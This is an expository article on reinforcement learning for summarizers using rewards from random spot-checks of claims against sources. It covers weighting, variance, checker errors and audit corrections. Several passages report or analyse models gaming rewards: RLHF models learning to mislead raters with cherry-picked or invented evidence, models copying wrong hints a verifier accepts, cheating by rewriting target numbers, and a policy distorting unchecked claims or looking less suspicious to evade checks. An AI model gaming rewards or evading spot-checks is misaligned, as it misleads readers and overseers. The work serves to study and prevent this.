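# Training summarizers on rewards from random spot-checks

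## How a summarizer is trained on occasional source checks

A summarizer is a language model that reads a set of documents and writes a shorter text to be read in their place. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning. The model writes summaries, some procedure gives each summary a number called its reward, and training makes summaries with high rewards more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this with Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had people compare pairs of summaries, trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which summary people would prefer, and then trained the summarizer to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

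Spot-checks add evidence from the sources. A checker picks a few statements from a summary at random, compares them with the documents, and takes points off for any that misrepresent those documents. Checking only these statements saves work, but a model can misstate something in most of its summaries and usually lose no points for it. It is far from obvious whether training a model hard on such a reward still produces honest summaries.

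### Why a summary of many sources is hard to grade

People ask for a summary because reading the sources would take too long, and a grader has the same problem. A grader can easily spot an inaccurate news summary by reading the article, as Stiennon and colleagues noted, but reading twenty long documents to check one summary is much less practical. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports hallucinations (here, statements that the documents do not support) in 12 of 40 answers that three commercial assistants gave about a document collection, and argues that checking the answers may use up the time the tools save. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examines deep research reports, which are long syntheses that a model writes after searching the literature. One such report may contain hundreds of claims, and verifying a single claim can take hours.

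Automated checking is also expensive. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates that a judge model with web search would have cost $344,064 in search fees over 300 training steps, with 32,768 samples per step and one search per sample. A summary with dozens of claims would need many searches.

A rater who doesn't read the sources can only reward answers that sound right. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared pairs of answers, mostly by models with web search. Users favoured answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in a statistical model of the votes). These are correlations, and the check on what each citation supported covered only about 800 conversations. Readers who can open the sources may behave differently.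 Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers with access to the cited papers and found that the researchers preferred fewer but more varied citations. Four language models that judged the same pairs without access to the papers favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did.

Even with access to the source, a rater may misjudge whether a summary is faithful. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply that rule when they give one verdict on a whole summary. They had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the human verdicts with each summary's lowest sentence score and with its average. On two of four benchmarks, the average tracked the human verdicts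 better than the lowest score did for all five models, and on the other two it did so for three of the five. The researchers also reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had judged faithful. Between 50% and 89% of those sentences, depending on the benchmark, were unfaithful. Most of these summaries were only a few sentences long. In a summary where 38 of 40 claims are supported, the average is 0.95, and a rater who goes by overall impression would very likely pass it.

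Training on human approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model in place of human raters. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Approval rose, but accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another, and the model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. The study covered only question answering and programming, so applying its results to summarizers is an inference, but cherry-picked evidence would help a summarizer win approval just as well.

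### Honesty, claims and distortions

A summary is "honest" here if it is faithful to its sources, both in what it states and in what it leaves out, whatever the model intended. A summary that accurately reports a mistaken source is therefore honest. Stiennon and colleagues used nearly the same standard, judging how faithfully a summary conveys the original to a reader who sees only the summary. Huang and colleagues grade claims against the wider scientific literature, so an accurate summary of a mistaken source could fail.

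A *claim* is one statement in a summary that a checker can compare with the sources. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, uses a program that extracts individual claims, sorts them into six types, and keeps only those that outside evidence can settle. The program also traces the sources of claims that have no citation of their own but are supported elsewhere in the report, which a check limited to cited sentences would miss.

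A *distortion* is a claim, omission or emphasis that misrepresents the sources. Gross errors, such as a swapped name, are easier to catch. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists shifted quantities, reversed causes and reordered events among the subtle distortions that remain hard to detect reliably. A spot-check that samples claims from the summary misses omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to sample.

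### One training step

Suppose a user asks for an overview of 20 sources, and the model's overview makes 40 claims. Two of them distort their sources. One changes "may reduce" to "reduces", and the other gives the wrong year. That would be a fairly good summary by current standards. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of the claims in financial research reports could not be verified from their citations. In one report, the date given for the British competition authority closing an investigation was February 2024, but the date on the cited page was 3 November.

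At each training step, the trainer takes a request and its sources and samples several summaries from the *policy*, which is the summarizer treated as a probability distribution over possible summaries. Each summary gets an *automatic reward*, a score given without anyone reading the sources, typically a reward model's rating. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) trained summarizers on an automatic score for topic overlap, which took less than two seconds per example to compute. A summary can match the sources on every topic and still misreport what they say.

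The next step is the *spot-check*, which compares a randomly chosen part of the summary with its sources. The trainer draws two of the 40 claims, and a person or a stronger system reads the sources behind them. *MaxIM* (2026) includes a prompt for having a strong model mark each claim as entailed by the source, contradicted by it, or neutral, meaning that the source does not support it. A trainer could flag any claim marked contradicted or neutral.

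The draw includes at least one of the two distortions with probability 0.099. Forty claims form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 possible pairs, and 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 of them contain only undistorted claims, so the draw misses both distortions with probability 703/780, or about 90%. Only one of the 780 pairs contains both distortions.

A checker who draws a distorted claim may also fail to recognize the distortion. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the material that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields, and the specialists got 60.8% of them right. Four in five of the hidden claims were false, so the specialists recognized between about half of the false claims, if they passed every true one, and about three quarters, if they rejected every true one. Machine checkers do better on easier material. The best of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested disagreed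 with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, but most of the sentences came from short summaries of single documents.

Five quantities describe the scheme. The last column gives their values for a simple version of the example in which the checker makes no mistakes.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | check probability | chance that the draw includes a given claim | 2/40 = 0.05 |
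| s | detection rate | chance that the checker recognizes a distortion in the draw | 1 |
| f | false-flag rate | chance that the checker wrongly marks an honest claim in the draw as distorted | 0 |
| F | penalty | reward that the summary loses when a check flags a claim | 4 |
| g | gain from distortion | extra cheap reward that a distorted claim earns over an honest one | 0.5 |

The trainer combines the two parts into one number,

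$$R = C - F \cdot K,$$

where C is the cheap reward and K is the number of flagged claims in the draw. The *full-check reward* is what the summary would receive if the checker went through all 40 claims. *Inverse-probability weighting* connects the two: the trainer divides a sampled result by its chance of being sampled, so that the average comes out right. With q = 0.05 every flag counts twenty times, which makes up for the nineteen draws in twenty that leave a given claim out, provided that the draw and the checker meet certain conditions. The trainer may also prefer a *targeted check*, whose probability depends on features of the summary, such as how suspicious it looks. Claims then no longer share a single q.

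The closest precedent for parts of this loop is *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). A summarizer wrote a summary of a news article, a classifier scored whether the article entailed the summary, and the summarizer was trained on that score. However, each summary had only one source, and the classifier scored every summary in full. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) addresses the scarcity of good grading. It used a small number of expert grades to correct a weaker grader, rather than to subtract penalties directly. The tasks were writing short stories and research plans, and a stronger model played the expert. Neither experiment drew claims at random, so conclusions about spot-checked summarizers still rely on inference.

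### From rewards to an update

Training aims to raise the average reward J of the summaries that the policy writes. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ so that this average grows fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the request with its sources, y is a summary, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y. The term with the logarithm is the change in parameters that makes y more likely. The reward multiplies this change, and the expectation averages the result over all the summaries the policy might write. In practice the trainer estimates that average from the handful of summaries it sampled.

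Raw rewards make a poor guide with so few samples. If every summary scores between 5 and 7, all of them pull the model towards themselves, and the differences that matter are small by comparison. Trainers therefore use the *advantage*, which measures how much better a summary scored than the others written for the same request. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, it is

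$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of summary i, $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Summaries above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) describes the update. The division by the standard deviation is optional. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, leave it out, because it gives extra weight to requests on which all the rewards are nearly alike.

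A group of four summaries shows how a spot-check changes these numbers. Summary B contains the two distortions, each of which adds half a point to its reward before any spot-check. The other three summaries contain no distortions. The advantages below are calculated without the division.

| Summary | Cheap reward | Advantage if the draw misses both distortions | Reward if it catches one | Advantage in that case |
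|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | +1 |
| B | 7 | +1 | 3 | −2 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 6 | +1 |

About nine times in ten, B, the distorted summary, gets the highest advantage of the four, and training makes it more likely. About one time in ten, it gets the lowest. Averaged over all possible draws, B's advantage is about +0.7, so a penalty of 4 is too small here to make training discourage B on average. The draw also affects the other summaries. A flag on B lowers the group's average reward, which raises C's advantage from −1 to 0 even though C's text hasn't changed.

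If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows with its version of the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. With a spot-check reward, the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the source check nearly always varies a little within a group. A group in which the checker flags nothing therefore still moves the policy in whatever direction that part favours.

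Trainers can limit how far the policy drifts from the model they started with. Stiennon et al. and Roit et al. both add a term that lowers the reward as this drift grows. The weight of that term largely determines how strongly training optimizes the rest of the reward.

### Three separate questions

Saying that a spot-check reward "works" can mean several things. One is that the reward is right on average: if the trainer repeated the random draw many times on the same summary, the mean would equal the full-check reward. This depends only on the scoring rule, regardless of whether anyone trains a model on it.

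A reward that is correct on average may still be hard to learn from. When nine draws in ten miss both distortions, the reward can vary a great deal by chance, and the algorithm uses it only after comparing it with the rest of the group and perhaps rescaling it.

Finally, a clean reward signal does not prevent distortion once a policy maximizes the reward. If a distortion gains more reward from the cheap grader than it loses in expected penalties, the best policy distorts, and better training only gets there sooner. The same is true of distortions that the checker does not recognize. Hard optimization does find such flaws in a reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against their reward model improved the summaries, but with further training the model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Ye and Benton saw something similar when they trained on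 the cheap grader alone. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, and at their peak they had made up only 8% of the achievable improvement for stories and 39% for research plans.

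## What the spot-check reward measures on average

The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published inverse-probability weighting in 1952 as a way to estimate totals from surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled. For a summary, the total is the number of points it would lose if the checker went through every claim.

### The average over all possible draws

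Suppose a full check deducts L points from a summary for each claim the checker flags. To deduct the same amount on average, a spot-check with check probability q needs a penalty of F = L/q per flag. With L = 1 and q = 0.05, the penalty is 20 points.

For claim i, let $v_i$ be 1 if the checker would flag the claim and 0 otherwise. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the draw includes the claim and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i$ be its check probability. A summary y with n claims and cheap reward C(y) receives

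$$\hat R(y) = C(y) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{I_i}{q_i}\, L\, v_i .$$

Once the summary exists, only the $I_i$ are random. Each has an average of $q_i$, which cancels the division:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(y) \mid y\big] = C(y) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q_i}{q_i}\, L\, v_i = C(y) - L\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i .$$

The right-hand side is the full-check reward. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on one another, so the equality holds even though drawing one claim makes the others less likely to be drawn.

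In the earlier example of four summaries, Summary B has a cheap reward of 7 and two distortions among its 40 claims, so its full-check reward with L = 1 is 5. The table covers all 780 pairs of claims that the trainer might draw, assuming the checker makes no mistakes. Its advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Draw | Pairs | B's reward | B's advantage | C's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
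| Neither distortion | 703 | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| One distortion | 76 | −13 | −14 | +4 |
| Both distortions | 1 | −33 | −29 | +9 |
| Average | | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

B never gets a reward of 5 on a single draw. Its reward is 2 points too high about nine times in ten, and at least 18 points too low the rest of the time.

The same arithmetic explains why the earlier penalty of 4 was too small. At q = 0.05, it is equivalent on average to a full check that deducts 0.2 points per distortion, which is less than the half point each distortion had earned B.

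### From the reward to the gradient

The policy gradient multiplies the reward by a direction that depends on the text and the model. The random choice of what to check affects only the reward. Averaging over these choices therefore replaces the spot-check reward with the full-check reward, so the expected gradient is the same as with a full check.

Subtracting the group's mean preserves this result, because a mean is also a sum. With a full check, the four summaries would score 6, 5, 5 and 6, and B and C would each have an advantage of −0.5. The last row of the table gives the same values.

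*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for coding and arithmetic tasks, in which a basic test accepts some wrong responses and a stronger, more resource-intensive test can expose them. For a fixed batch of responses, the auditing scheme affects the expected gradient only through one product for each wrong response, the chance of auditing it times the change in its reward if the audit exposes it. Two schemes with the same products have the same expected gradient, even if one audits whole groups of responses together and the other picks responses singly. The proof uses only the linearity of sums and means, so it carries over to claims within a summary, but it fails if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation. Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers can also make the average parameter change differ from the one under a full check,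 even when the average gradient is the same.

### Rewards that are not sums over claims

The derivation handles claims one at a time, so it doesn't apply when the reward depends on several claims jointly. Suppose the trainer wants to give 1 point to a summary whose claims are all correct and 0 to any other, including B. If the trainer awards the point whenever both drawn claims pass, B gets it in 703 of 780 draws, for an average of 0.90. No other way of scoring the two claims would fix this, because the average of any such score is a sum of terms that each involve at most two claims, while "all correct" is a product of 40 factors, one per claim.

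The trainer can fix this reward by checking fewer summaries more thoroughly. For example, the trainer could give every summary 1 point, pick one summary in twenty at random, check all its claims, and subtract 20 points if any fail. B then gets 1 point in nineteen cases out of twenty and −19 in the other, which averages to 0. The trainer still checks an average of two claims per summary.

Losses that depend on two claims are a milder case. Two sentences may each match their sources but give a false impression together. Checking a random pair can reveal this, but the chance of drawing a given pair is 1 in 780, so the trainer would have to multiply the loss by 780.

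The share of correct claims can be written as a sum if the trainer knows the number of claims in the summary, n, because each distortion then lowers the share by 1/n. Dividing by the number of claims checked instead can bias the average score. Suppose the trainer checks each claim independently with probability q = 0.05, records the share of checked claims that pass, and gives full marks if no claims are checked. Take two summaries in which half the claims are distorted, so both should score 0.5. One has 10 claims and goes unchecked 60% of the time, so it averages 0.80. The other has 40 claims and goes unchecked 13% of the time, so it averages 0.56. A model trained on these scores would learn to write less. Dividing each flag by q and by the full number of claims gives both summaries 0.5 on average.

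### Zero, mistaken and predictable check probabilities

Every claim must have some chance of being drawn. Suppose that 30 of B's 40 claims carry citations, that the trainer draws two claims from those 30, and that the wrong year is in an uncited sentence. Each cited claim then has a 1/15 chance of being checked, so a flag deducts 15 points. The cited distortion lowers B's average reward by 1 point, as it should, but the wrong year doesn't lower it at all, so the average is 6 instead of 5. No weight can correct this, because the wrong year is never drawn.

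The trainer must also know the actual check probability, which may differ from the planned one. Checkers might give up on half of the draws that lead to very long documents and record those claims as passed. The actual check probability for such claims is then 0.025, but the trainer still multiplies by 20. If the wrong year comes from a long document, it lowers B's average reward by half a point, to 5.5. A claim extractor that merges or drops sentences without recording it causes the same kind of error. The trainer can avoid some of these errors by recording which checks were finished, but it still has to estimate how likely the checkers were to finish each one.

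The draw should also come after the text is final, because nothing about it may influence what the model writes. If the trainer picks claims 7 and 23 in advance for every summary of a certain request, and the model has learned this from earlier rounds, the model can distort any other claim without penalty. B would then receive a reward of 7 every time, although its full-check reward is 5. The derivation treats each verdict $v_i$ as fixed while averaging over the draw, which is invalid here because the verdicts depend on the draw. A secret draw made before the model starts writing does no harm, provided that it does not repeat in a way the model could learn.

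### Checking suspicious summaries more often

The check probability can vary between summaries. Suppose the trainer finds B suspicious and draws 8 of its claims instead of 2. The check probability rises to 0.2 and the penalty per flag falls to 5 points, so the two distortions still lower the reward by 2 × 0.2 × 5 = 2 points on average. A trainer can thus concentrate checks where they seem useful without changing the goal of training, as long as it divides the penalty by the probability it used and keeps that probability above zero.

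If the trainer keeps the cost of a flag at 20 points instead, the goal changes. B now loses 8 points on average and ends up with −1. Take another summary with the same cheap reward and two equally serious distortions, written so smoothly that the trainer draws only one of its claims. Its check probability is 0.025, it loses 1 point on average, and it ends up with 6. The two summaries are equally distorted but differ by 7 points. On average, training now maximizes

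$$C(y) - F\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(y)\, v_i ,$$

and a policy can raise this number either by distorting less or by looking less suspicious. Under correct weighting, a less suspicious appearance gains nothing on average.

### The checker's mistakes survive the averaging

Weighting recovers, on average, the penalty the checker would give if it checked all 40 claims. If the checker is unreliable, that may be far from the correct penalty. Suppose the detection rate is s = 0.6 and the false-flag rate is f = 0.05, with L = 1 as before. On average, B loses 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points for its distortions and 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 points for its honest claims, a total of 3.1. An honest summary of the same length loses 2 points. The difference between the two is 1.1 points, but it would be 2 with a perfect checker. Drawing more claims would estimate the 1.1 more precisely without changing it. False flags also penalize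 length, since an honest summary with 20 claims loses only 1 point.

A trainer who knew both rates could correct these errors on average by replacing each verdict v with (v − f)/(s − f). In the example, a flag would then count as 1.73 distortions and a pass as −0.09. This works only if the rates are the same for every claim. They probably are not, because a wrong year is easier to recognize than a missing "may".

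### Information that cheap rewards cannot supply

Despite these limits, a spot-check can test whether a sentence matches its source, which a reward model that never sees the sources cannot do. Such a model gives a sentence containing "reduces" the same score whether the source uses "reduces" or "may reduce". Collecting more of its ratings would give a more precise estimate of the sentence's appeal, but no information about whether the source supports it. A checker can usually find that out by reading the cited passage once.

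*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) turns this intuition into three theorems. They apply to training in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each response. The verifier is assumed to accept every correct response, but it also accepts some wrong ones, called accepted errors here. The theorems concern how much can be learned about these errors from the complete training record, which includes all the prompts, responses and verdicts, as well as the model's parameters and gradients.

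The first theorem is that any alarm relying only on the training record has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. Suppose the same verifier is used in two situations. In one, every response it accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Its verdicts are identical in both, so the training runs and their records are identical too. The alarm must therefore go off equally often in both situations.

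Knowing that errors exist doesn't reveal which responses are wrong. For any division of the accepted responses into correct and wrong, the verifier's verdicts fit equally well if the two labels are swapped. A monitor's prediction about any given response is wrong under one of the two labelings, so no monitor can guarantee an error rate below one half under both.

The same swap rules out any guarantee of *selective control*, which means lowering the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct responses. An update that achieves this under one labelling does the reverse under the other. This limit also applies to a common safeguard, penalizing drift from the starting model. Moya and colleagues show that such a penalty bounds how much the probability of errors can change. If the starting model rarely errs and the bound is tight, errors stay rare, but the penalty does not favour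 correct responses over errors.

These theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every possible labelling. A monitor may still do well on a particular task, especially if it uses information about that task. A summarizer's sources are part of the request, so a program can find distortions by comparing the summary with them. This comparison is itself a check, and the limits apply to methods that replace it with rewards, confidence or training curves alone.

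### Using audits to correct the update

Moya and colleagues then add audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct, and use the results to correct the direction of the update. Ordinary training moves in the direction r, the gradient of the probability that the verifier accepts a response. The gradient of the probability of accepted errors is h, which they can estimate without auditing every response. For each audited error, they take the direction that makes it more likely and divide by the chance of auditing that response. They then add up the results and divide by the total number of responses in the batch. The estimate is unbiased under much the same conditions as before, namely known and positive audit probabilities and exact labels.

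The simplest correction moves the model along r − λh, where λ sets the strength of the correction. On average, this is the same as subtracting λ points from the reward for every accepted error, so it is the closest counterpart to a spot-check penalty. However, because correct responses and errors share parameters, making errors less likely may also make correct responses less likely.

The *projected audit correction* removes the part of h that lies along r and subtracts only the remainder, $h_\perp$. The correction then leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged at that moment. Whatever probability it takes from the errors must go to correct responses, since the verifier accepts nothing else. Moving along $r - \lambda h_\perp$ changes the probability of errors at the rate $h \cdot r - \lambda \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2$, so errors become rarer exactly when

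$$\lambda\, \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2 > h \cdot r .$$

The right-hand side is how strongly the verifier's reward pushes towards errors, and the correction has to outweigh it. This push can exist even though the verifier gives the same reward to errors and correct responses. Errors contribute more to the update when they make up a larger share of accepted responses, so a common error tends to become more common. The features that separate correct responses from rejected ones may also favour errors over correct responses, or the reverse.

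The theorem assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and audits that cover every error the policy produces. Partial coverage can be enough if the errors auditors see push the model in roughly the same direction as those they miss. When the pressure persists, the theorem gives an upper bound on the share of errors but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero. A stronger correction lowers the bound.

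Moya and colleagues tested the method on the language model Qwen2-0.5B, which had to turn six digits into a 12-digit answer by replacing each digit with a pair according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it produced a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 responses in all, and audited each accepted response with probability 1, 0.5 or 0.25. The results below are averages over five runs on 32 test prompts, with four responses per prompt.

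| Training | Audit probability | Correct (%) | Accepted errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO without audits | – | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Simple correction | 1 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Projected correction | 1 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Simple correction | 0.5 | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| Projected correction | 0.5 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Simple correction | 0.25 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction | 0.25 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

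Without audits, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time, and the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses reversed this and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 under full auditing. The projection helped mainly early on. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, but the simple correction caught up by the end.

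These results are encouraging for sparse checks, but they don't test inverse-probability weighting. The trainer rescaled every correction to match the size of the optimizer's step. Since all accepted responses in a run had the same audit probability, dividing by it multiplied the whole correction by a constant, which the rescaling then removed. So a rare flag never produced an enormous update, as a 20-point penalty might. The task was also much simpler than summarization. Each response was either right or wrong as a whole, the audits made no mistakes, and there was one obvious shortcut to suppress.

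The projected correction did badly in a harder test, in which Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown-Code. In this arithmetic task, the model can cheat by rewriting the target number in its own solution file. The original method wrecked the policy within one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer. In their single run, the share of cheating responses rose from about a quarter to 64.8%, compared with 15.2% without the projection. They point out that the method leaves the proxy reward intact, so each step continues to reinforce cheating, and the projected correction cannot directly oppose that reward. A spot-check penalty can.

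### Equal averages can lead to different models

An unbiased gradient estimate is correct on average at one fixed policy, but training uses one draw at a time, and each update changes the policy that writes the next summaries. In the 40-claim example, the rare update that makes B less likely is at least fourteen times as strong as the usual one. Unbiasedness doesn't determine how quickly the model improves or whether the large updates damage it.

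On Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared a full audit with an unbiased correction that audited randomly chosen groups of responses. The correction divided the resulting change in advantages by the audit probability, 0.28, so its expected update on any given batch equalled that of the full audit. Both nearly eliminated cheating. The baseline for accuracy was the researchers' own auditing rule, which uses the same audit budget on groups where few responses pass the basic test and accepts some bias to reduce noise. Across three runs, models trained with the full audit finished within about two percentage points of models trained with this rule on new problems, while those trained with the unbiased correction finished 8.0 to 11.5 points below the baseline.

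The comparison suggests that the full audit's average update did not cause the loss. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the estimate and the way the scheme distributed its audits, though they could not identify which part of the randomness was responsible. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its audits brought a more trusted reward into training, and the researchers varied audit frequency while holding the expected penalty constant. Frequency still affected the outcome, and the paper attributes part of the effect to the variance of the training signal.

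## How noisy the reward is and what reduces the noise

A trainer can calculate in advance how much randomness to expect. Suppose a summary has n claims, D of them distorted, and the trainer draws m claims for a checker who makes no mistakes. If the checker flags K of them, the trainer estimates D as $\hat D = (n/m)K$. Over all possible draws, this estimate averages D, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{D(n-D)}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-m}{m}.$$

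The second factor is the ratio of unchecked to checked claims, which is large when few of the claims are checked. If the penalty for each distortion is L = 1 point, the estimate equals the total points deducted, so the formula also gives the variance of the reward for a given summary.

### Telling one distortion from two

With 2 of 40 claims checked, each flag counts as 20 distortions. For a summary with two distortions, the estimated count has a variance of (2 × 38/39) × 19 = 37.0 and a standard deviation of about 6.1. For a summary with one distortion, the variance is 19 and the standard deviation is about 4.4. The average estimates for the two summaries differ by only 1.

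Suppose the trainer checks N summaries of each kind and compares the average estimates. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (37.0 + 19)/N. For the true difference of 1 to equal two standard errors, N must be 4 × 56.0, or about 224. The table shows the same calculation for more checks per summary.

| Claims checked per summary | Standard deviation, two distortions | Standard deviation, one distortion | Summaries needed of each kind | Checks needed for each kind |
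|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 224 | 448 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 106 | 425 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 47 | 377 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 | 236 |

A fallible checker makes the task much harder. With the earlier detection rate of 0.6 and false-flag rate of 0.05, the second distortion adds only 0.55 to the average estimate. False flags on honest claims also add noise. With two checks per summary, the trainer then needs about 1,380 summaries of each kind.

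The correction (v − f)/(s − f) from the previous section restores the average difference to 1, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, study the equivalent correction for mathematics models and warn that it can destabilize training when the divisor is small. Their alternative multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient by a weight that needs only one of the two error rates. Applied to claims, it would give a flagged claim a weight of f − 1 = −0.95 and a passed claim f = 0.05, so an honest claim would average 0 and a distorted one −0.55. These weights are the corrected verdicts multiplied by −0.55, so they keep the updates small but don't make any check more informative. In their experiments, both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and the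 alternative was more stable under heavy noise.

### What the noise does during training

When all eight summaries in a group have two distortions and the same reward before the spot-check, and the trainer draws two claims from each, the checker finds no distortions in 44% of such groups and flags exactly one summary in another 38%. The flagged summary typically loses 20 points, so its advantage is −17.5 and the other seven each get +2.5, although all eight are equally distorted. These errors cancel over many groups, but any single update depends mostly on which claims were drawn.

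Flags also become rarer as the model improves. When only one summary in ten contains a single distortion, 96% of the groups produce no flag, and in those groups only the reward that doesn't depend on spot-checks changes the policy.

Suppose the model habitually drops "may", which earns it half a point each time. With one claim in twenty checked, there is about an even chance that the first 13 instances all go unchecked, and one chance in ten that the first 45 do. With a penalty of 20 points per flag, the habit loses half a point per instance on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The model must drop "may" about 300 times before the expected loss equals two standard errors. If its update steps are small enough, the model averages over these instances and learns to stop dropping the word. If the steps are large, the reward from early unchecked instances can make the habit common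 before the first flag.

A habit that spreads early may also be harder to reverse. Moya and colleagues simulated training on a verifier's reward alone in contextual bandits, simple problems with one decision per round. They varied what share of the responses the verifier accepted were wrong at the start of training. When that share was 10%, accuracy rose with the reward. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

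One way to reduce the noise is to make rare events more frequent in a simulator and weight each outcome by its true probability divided by its simulated one. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) did this in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* to estimate the long-run reward of a fixed policy when an unlikely event could change that reward drastically. In one test, the event had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of about 10,000. The standard algorithm was less accurate than theirs even with 2,300 times as many simulated steps. In another test, they simulated a telecommunications network in which each link fails about once in four years. Their algorithm learned to make each link fail about every 54 days and quickly settled on a stable estimate, while the standard algorithm's estimates fluctuated widely.

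Neither test trained a policy, and the events did not depend on the agent's actions. The larger difference is that Frank and colleagues could generate extra failures in software, whereas a trainer who wants more flags must pay someone to read more sources.

Deciding how much reading to pay for is hard even in very small problems. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that must pay a query cost to see a reward. Computing the long-term value of this information is intractable even when the agent only chooses repeatedly among a few options, so the paper compares rules of thumb. In one example from *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018), the agent should pay at every step, because every later reward bears on its first choice. These agents choose when to look, whereas a summarizer must not influence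 which summaries are checked. But a trainer setting a budget for spot-checks must also weigh the value of seeing more rewards against the cost of the reading.

### More checks per summary or more summaries

According to the first table, going from two to four checks per summary reduces the total number of checks by only 5%. Even that reduction depends on all summaries of a kind containing the same number of distortions. In practice the number varies, so a trainer who wants the policy's average must sample enough summaries to cover this variation.

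Let V be the variance of D between summaries, and let S be the average of D(n − D)/(n − 1). With a total budget of B checks, m per summary, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big[nS + m\,(V - S)\Big].$$

Checking each summary more thoroughly therefore helps when V is smaller than S and hurts when V is larger. If every claim has the same independent 5% chance of being distorted, V and S both equal 1.9 and the choice makes no difference. If instead one summary in ten has 20 distortions and the rest have none, V is 36 and S is about 1, so checking a few claims in each of many summaries is much better. In practice, checking more summaries also requires generating more of them.

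*DepthBenchCAD* (2026) describes the same trade-off in the evaluation of five systems that write programs. Inspecting each program more thoroughly did not improve the estimate for every system, and even complete inspection could not make up for having fewer independent programs. Programs from the same template tended to resemble one another. Confidence intervals calculated as if these programs were independent contained the true value 91.8% of the time, compared with 95.3% for intervals that accounted for the resemblance. Summaries of the same documents probably share mistakes too, so 224 summaries of one request would provide less information about the policy than 224 summaries of different requests.

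Larger batches reduce the noise in each update, but halving the standard error takes four times as many summaries. A lower learning rate has a similar effect because it averages updates over several batches, but training takes longer. A trainer can also divide a fixed budget unevenly among requests. *DUET* (2026) generates more responses for prompts whose responses produce widely varying gradients, adjusting for the compute needed to generate them. For a summarizer, these might be requests on which earlier checks found many distortions, because an occasional large penalty makes the gradients vary more.

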